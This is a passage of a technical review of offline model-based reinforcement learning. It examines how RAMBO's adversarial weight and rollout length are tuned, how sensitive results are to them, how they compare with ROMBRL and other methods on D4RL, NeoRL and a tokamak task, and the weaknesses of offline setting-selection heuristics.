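The ablation can't settle this, because its best rule both adds the correction and learns the multiplier, which the other two rules keep fixed. The large improvement may therefore have come from learning the multiplier. Chen and colleagues attribute it to anticipating adjustments in the boundary of the uncertainty set, but the radius is fixed and the boundary doesn't move. Only the penalty for crossing it changes. The ablation lacks an alternating rule with a learned multiplier and no correction, run once with the same number of model updates as ROMBRL and once with more.

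## What do experiments show about setting the weight?

The theory doesn't determine which adversarial weight to use, so Rigter and colleagues looked for one by trial. On each of 18 D4RL datasets (twelve for the simulated robots and six for AntMaze), they tried three settings: $w = 0.0003$ with simulated runs of $k = 2$ or $k = 5$ steps, and $w = 0$ with $k = 5$. They trained each setting with five random seeds, and the 270 training runs took about 150 GPU-days. Each run's score is the average over ten test episodes in each of its last ten training iterations.

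For their main results, they kept the setting that scored best on each dataset in the simulator. They note that most model-based offline methods are tuned this way. But this requires testing in the real environment, which an offline user can't do. They therefore also report results for settings picked by a heuristic that needs only the critic's values, and for training without the adversarial term.

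| How the setting was chosen | Total, 12 robot datasets | Total, 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in the simulator | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| Offline heuristic | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| $w = 0$, with the run lengths of the first row | 694.4 | 45.8 |

On the robot tasks, RAMBO had the highest total in the comparison, 826.2, ahead of MOReL with 773.0 and COMBO with 769.7. It did less well on the three medium-expert datasets, where it totalled 245.3 and CQL totalled 307.0. On AntMaze it was far behind IQL, which uses no dynamics model and scored 378.0.

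RAMBO scored best with $w = 0$, which removes the adversary, on eight of the 18 datasets. One of these eight results is uninformative, because all three settings scored 0 on that maze.

### How much does the adversarial term add?

The table overstates the benefit of the adversarial term, which appears to add 132 points on the robots. Online tuning could set $w = 0$ wherever the adversarial term hurt performance, whereas $w$ was fixed at 0 everywhere in the last row.

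A fairer comparison uses one setting for all twelve datasets. With $k = 5$ throughout, the scores total 740.1 at $w = 0.0003$ and 684.2 at $w = 0$. The adversarial term adds 56 points, and choosing the best setting for each dataset adds another 86. So this choice raises the total more than the adversarial term does at its usual weight.

The effect also differs sharply between robots. Each cell below gives the score at $w = 0.0003$, then the score at $w = 0$, both with $k = 5$.

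| Robot | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21.3 / 15.1 | 92.8 / 47.5 | 93.5 / 36.7 | 83.3 / 77.6 | +114.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 38.2 / 40.0 | 77.6 / 75.5 | 68.9 / 64.7 | 93.7 / 92.9 | +5.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.2 / 11.5 | 76.8 / 86.9 | 62.1 / 85.0 | 31.7 / 50.8 | −63.4 |

The adversary helped on all four Hopper datasets, hurt on all four Walker2d datasets and made little difference on HalfCheetah.

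Not all of these differences are reliable. On Hopper medium-replay, the 57-point gap is about nine times its standard error (the amount by which a difference between two five-run averages typically varies by chance). On Walker2d medium-replay, the 23-point gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, because the scores at $w = 0.0003$ had a standard deviation of 33.5. The Walker2d medium gap is more reliable, at about four standard errors. The evidence that the adversary hurts on Walker2d therefore comes mainly from the medium dataset and the agreement among all four.

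Rigter and colleagues do not explain the pattern. They suggest that future work could identify which problems need no regularisation.

### Run length and divergence

The length of the simulated runs matters about as much as the weight. At $w = 0.0003$, shortening the runs from five steps to two lowered the score on Hopper medium-expert from 83.3 to 36.4 and on Walker2d medium-replay from 62.1 to 6.7. The same change raised the score on Walker2d medium-expert from 31.7 to 68.3.

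The critic diverged completely on Walker2d random, Hopper medium and one of the large mazes, each time with $w = 0.0003$ and $k = 2$. Either the adversary or the short runs may be the cause, because the three settings of $w$ and $k$ do not include $w = 0$ with $k = 2$. The critic's values also became extremely large or unstable on two Walker2d datasets at $w = 0$, so removing the adversary doesn't guarantee stable training.

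### Would the results hold up in fresh runs?

The highest of three noisy averages tends to overstate how well that setting performs, and Rigter and colleagues report scores from the same runs they used to choose the setting. To test their offline heuristic, however, they trained each setting it selected again with five new seeds. On six robot datasets, the heuristic selected the same setting as online tuning, so the two sets of runs can be compared. The original scores on these six total 512.9 and the new ones 519.0, which gives no sign that luck inflated the original scores.

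RAMBO's average score is also similar when others run it. On the nine robot datasets other than the random ones, it averages 83.7 in the original paper. Qiao and colleagues reran RAMBO with a public code library, OfflineRL-Kit, and their scores average 83.4. Chen and colleagues list 82.7, which they took from the same library's published results.

The scores agree less well on single datasets. Qiao and colleagues got 77.2 on Hopper medium-replay, compared with 96.6 originally, and 99.7 on Hopper medium-expert, compared with 83.3. In the original paper, all three settings scored 0 on two of the AntMaze datasets. Using the original paper's settings, Qiao and colleagues got 12.9 on one and 0 on the other. Differences of 10 or 20 points on one dataset can therefore come from the code or the length of training.

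### What happens at larger weights?

Rigter and colleagues report benchmark scores for only one weight above 0. Qiao and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1 on nine D4RL robot datasets.

On HalfCheetah medium-expert, Q-values showed no clear difference across the three smallest weights. At weights of 0.05 and 0.1, they diverged to very negative numbers. At 0.1, the gradient of the adversarial loss also exploded and training collapsed.

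The other datasets followed the same broad pattern. Weights up to 0.005 had almost no effect on Q-values or scores, whereas 0.05 and 0.1 made Q-values diverge and performance collapse. Exploding gradients were less common, occurring on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 (Hopper medium-replay and Hopper medium-expert) and on seven at 0.1.

So the Q-values can diverge without an exploding gradient, as they did on HalfCheetah medium-expert at 0.05. This is consistent with the earlier description of a model that drifts steadily toward lower values where no data constrain it. Someone monitoring only the size of the gradient would miss this failure. The two datasets where gradients exploded first both come from Hopper, the robot on which the adversary had the largest effect in the original experiments. That may be a coincidence, or the adversarial term may affect Hopper's model more strongly than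 the others.

The sweep leaves a tenfold gap between 0.005, where the weight has almost no effect, and 0.05, where training fails. Weights in that gap might produce a useful, intermediate degree of pessimism, or training might jump suddenly from almost no effect to failure. Testing 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would help settle this, especially since the calculation for Gaussian models showed that a resting point disappears at a weight of about 0.03.

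### Is "minimal tuning" compatible with high sensitivity?

Rigter and colleagues say that a fixed weight works well with minimal tuning, while Qiao and colleagues call RAMBO highly sensitive to the weight. These statements are compatible because they concern different parts of the range. A weight of 0.0003 is about 17 times smaller than 0.005 and 167 times smaller than 0.05, so someone who starts there can change it several-fold in either direction without reaching the unstable region. Raising the weight to 0.05 to get noticeably more pessimism will ruin the run.

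On this reading, Rigter and colleagues are right that a very small weight is a workable default on these robots, and Qiao and colleagues are right that the weight is a poor way to control the degree of pessimism. Still, "minimal" understates the tuning, which took 15 training runs per dataset, each scored in the real environment. The choice among only three settings made a difference of 86 points.

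The two papers do conflict on how much scores differ between weights of 0 and 0.0003. Qiao and colleagues found almost no difference, while Rigter and colleagues found a difference of 57 points on Hopper medium-replay, which Qiao and colleagues also included in their later sweep. Random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Training length may explain part of the conflict. Rigter and colleagues made 2 million model updates, while Qiao and colleagues trained for 1 million steps. If the number of model updates was also halved, so was the total adversarial pressure at a given weight. But a factor of two seems too small to explain the whole conflict, because even raising the weight from 0.0003 to 0.005 changed little in the later sweep. Differences between the two codebases or in the length of the simulated runs could also contribute. Running both codebases on Hopper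 medium-replay with identical settings would be an easy way to find out.

A good default on D4RL also doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues tested RAMBO on NeoRL, a benchmark that uses the same robots but has narrower data, collected by more cautious policies. RAMBO scored a total of 382.8 over nine datasets, compared with 466.3 for CQL and 456.4 for MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises uncertainty in the learned model. RAMBO's lead over CQL on the D4RL robots didn't carry over to NeoRL, though these scores don't isolate the effect of the weight.

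### How does a learned multiplier compare?

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL, which learns its multiplier, with the radius fixed at 10. They scored the finished policies in the ordinary simulator and in a noisy version that adds a random error to every change in the state, with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. The averages below leave out the random datasets and cover the other nine.

| Method | Ordinary simulator | With 5% noise |
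|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC (no dynamics model) | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| CQL (no dynamics model) | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL beat RAMBO by 10 points without noise and by 27 with noise. Without noise, ROMBRL was slightly behind MOBILE and level with EDAC. Worst-case planning thus showed an advantage over the best alternatives when the environment changed, but not in the environment that produced the data, where protection against estimation error should show.

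RAMBO's drop under noise is hard to interpret because its clean average comes from the code library's published results and its noisy average from runs by Chen and colleagues, so the two may not describe the same trained policies. The drop is also concentrated in two datasets. With noise, RAMBO scored 13.7 on Walker2d medium and 19.5 on Walker2d medium-expert, compared with 86.9 and 68.3 in the original paper. These two datasets account for about three quarters of the total difference from the original scores. At $w = 0.0003$ and $k = 5$, RAMBO's scores on Walker2d medium-expert had a standard deviation of 49.8 even without noise, so failed training may explain some of the drop. Testing the same policies in both the clean and noisy simulators would separate the effect of noise from that of failed training.

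Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on three tasks in a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The policy must make a property of the plasma follow a target, and the score is minus the total tracking error. The data comprise 111,305 transitions, and the test simulator is itself a learned model with random outcomes. ROMBRL averaged −47.1 and RAMBO −167.6. RAMBO's fixed weight probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because MOBILE, which has no adversarial weight, scored −155.5.

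### Three seeds and Cohen's d

Each of ROMBRL's results averages three training runs, so one bad run can change the average a lot. On Hopper medium-expert with noise, MOBILE averaged 79.6 with a standard deviation of 45.5. Two runs at about 112 and one at about 15 would produce those numbers. If the third run had also scored about 112, MOBILE's nine-dataset average would rise from 85.3 to 88.9, and ROMBRL's lead would shrink from 8.1 points to 4.5.

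To judge whether their improvements are real, Chen and colleagues use Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the runs. They treat a value of at least 2 as statistically significant. But Cohen's $d$ is an effect size. It measures how large a difference is relative to the spread, whereas a significance test must also take the number of runs into account. With $n$ runs per method, the usual $t$ statistic is

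$$t = d\,\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With three runs each and $d = 2$, $t$ is about 2.45. This is below the usual 5% significance threshold, which is 2.78 for so few runs. Reaching that threshold would require a $d$ of about 2.3.

Most of the reported differences pass this stricter test. Across all twelve noisy robot datasets, $d$ is 4.1 against MOBILE and 22.9 against RAMBO. On the tokamak tasks, however, $d$ against RAMBO is only 1.9, below even Chen and colleagues' own threshold, although they describe the improvement over every rival as significant. RAMBO's average there is much worse, but its results varied so widely that three runs are too few to establish the size of the gap.

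These tests account only for variation between seeds, so they can't detect unequal tuning. Chen and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues each introduced a method meant to improve on RAMBO, and people usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's. The close agreement on RAMBO's clean average is reassuring, but there is no such check on its noisy scores or its behaviour at large weights.

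### Why is the weight hard to choose from data alone?

A user with only a dataset has several ways to compare two trained policies, and all of them can mislead.

**Fit to held-out data** can reveal when the weight is so large that the model no longer predicts recorded transitions. But the adversarial term pulls the model away from the data, so this test tends to favour $w = 0$. It also cannot measure how the model behaves where there are no recorded transitions, which is where pessimism is supposed to work.

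A larger weight lowers a policy's value in its own model by design. Choosing the highest value would favour policies that exploit an optimistic model, and choosing the lowest would favour whichever adversary had made its model most pessimistic.

Testing both policies in the maximum-likelihood model gives them the same test conditions, but a policy trained with $w = 0$ may have learned to exploit that model's errors. If so, the same errors that misled its training would also inflate its score.

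Importance sampling estimates a new policy's return by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. A run's weight is the product of the weights for each step. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each recorded action, a 1,000-step run receives a weight of about 21,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

**Fitting a new critic.** One can freeze the finished policy and train a separate critic to estimate its value from recorded transitions. This avoids the multiplying weights, but the new critic has to extrapolate when the policy chooses actions missing from the data. The user again has to choose settings, this time the critic's, without the environment.

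### RAMBO's offline heuristic

Rigter and colleagues use the simpler rule mentioned earlier. For each setting, they add the critic's final average Q-value to the variance of that average late in training, then choose the setting with the lowest sum. They reason that the critic's values should be low, as a sign of pessimism, and stable.

The rule worked fairly well on the robots. Its chosen settings scored a total of 778.0 in the original runs and 785.5 in the new ones, better than using $w = 0.0003$ and $k = 5$ everywhere. It found the best setting on six of the twelve datasets but missed it on all four HalfCheetah datasets. Its largest loss in score was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where it chose a setting with a sum of 987 that scored 78.1 over one with a sum of 1,009 that scored 93.7. On Walker2d random, the only two settings whose critics had not fully diverged had sums of 120 million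 and 2.5 billion. The rule picked the setting with the smaller sum, which scored 0.2, while the other scored 11.5.

Some of its successes were close calls:

| Hopper medium-replay | Heuristic (lower is better) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.0003$, $k = 2$ | 262.4 | 96.6 |
| $w = 0$, $k = 5$ | 263.4 | 36.7 |
| $w = 0.0003$, $k = 5$ | 309.1 | 93.5 |

The choice between the best and the worst setting depended on a difference of 1.0 in the heuristic, and the second-best setting had by far the highest sum. On Hopper medium-expert, the choice between a setting that scored 83.3 and one that scored 36.4 depended on a difference of 1.3. A different set of seeds could easily have reversed either choice.

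The heuristic did badly on AntMaze. Its total of 37.8 was a little over half the online-tuned total and lower than the 45.8 for training with no adversary, although these averages are noisy. On one of the medium mazes, the three sums lay between −72.4 and −71.2, and the heuristic picked the setting with the lowest sum. That setting scored 3.8 in the original runs, compared with 23.2 for the best setting.

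Another weakness in the rule's design is that it adds an average to a variance, which have different units. If all rewards were multiplied by 10, the average would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the rule could lead to a different setting for essentially the same problem.

The second weakness, which is more serious for anyone who wants to try larger weights, is that the rule ranks lower Q-values as better without limit. If an adversary had driven the values down to −10,000 and training had settled there, the sum would be about −10,000, and the rule would select that run over every sensible one. The rule works for RAMBO because the candidate weights are 0 and 0.0003, both well below the region where Qiao and colleagues saw values collapse. Rigter and colleagues chose 0.0003 because they found it generally performed well, so their offline selection starts from a shortlist that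 already reflects experience with these tasks.

Known limits on the rewards also limit the true values, so a user can avoid the worst choices by rejecting any run whose critic's estimates fall far outside that range. This check would catch a collapse like the one at −10,000 and most of the runs with sums in the millions, but it could not separate the first two settings in the table above.

### Other ways to choose

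Rigter and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to select settings for offline reinforcement learning, and cite two studies of the problem. Paine and colleagues (2020) ranked trained policies using value estimates from logged data. The rankings were reliable only when they carefully chose both the learning algorithm and the method of estimating values. Zhang and Jiang (2021) looked for a selection method with no settings of its own, so that users would not have to tune it too. Neither study involved an adversarial model, where the critic learns partly from deliberately pessimistic data.

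RAMBO's results suggest another approach: borrowing the weight from a similar problem. One can fix $k = 5$ and give each dataset whichever of the two weights had the higher total score on the same robot's other three datasets. This gives 0.0003 for every Hopper and HalfCheetah dataset and 0 for every Walker2d dataset. The scores add up to 803.5, which is better than the offline heuristic and only 23 points below full online tuning.

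This is a small test on closely related datasets. The medium-expert dataset, for example, includes data from the same kind of policy as the medium dataset. The test also uses simulator scores for the other three datasets, so it isn't purely offline. But an engineer often has a rough simulator of the machine, or an older version of it, and could tune the weight there before training on the real records. RAMBO's scores suggest that such a weight might transfer between datasets from one robot, but they give little reason to expect transfer from Hopper to Walker2d.

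Replacing the weight with a radius still leaves a parameter to tune. ROMI, the method of Qiao and colleagues, has no adversarial weight, but they tried radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on each task and kept the one that performed best.
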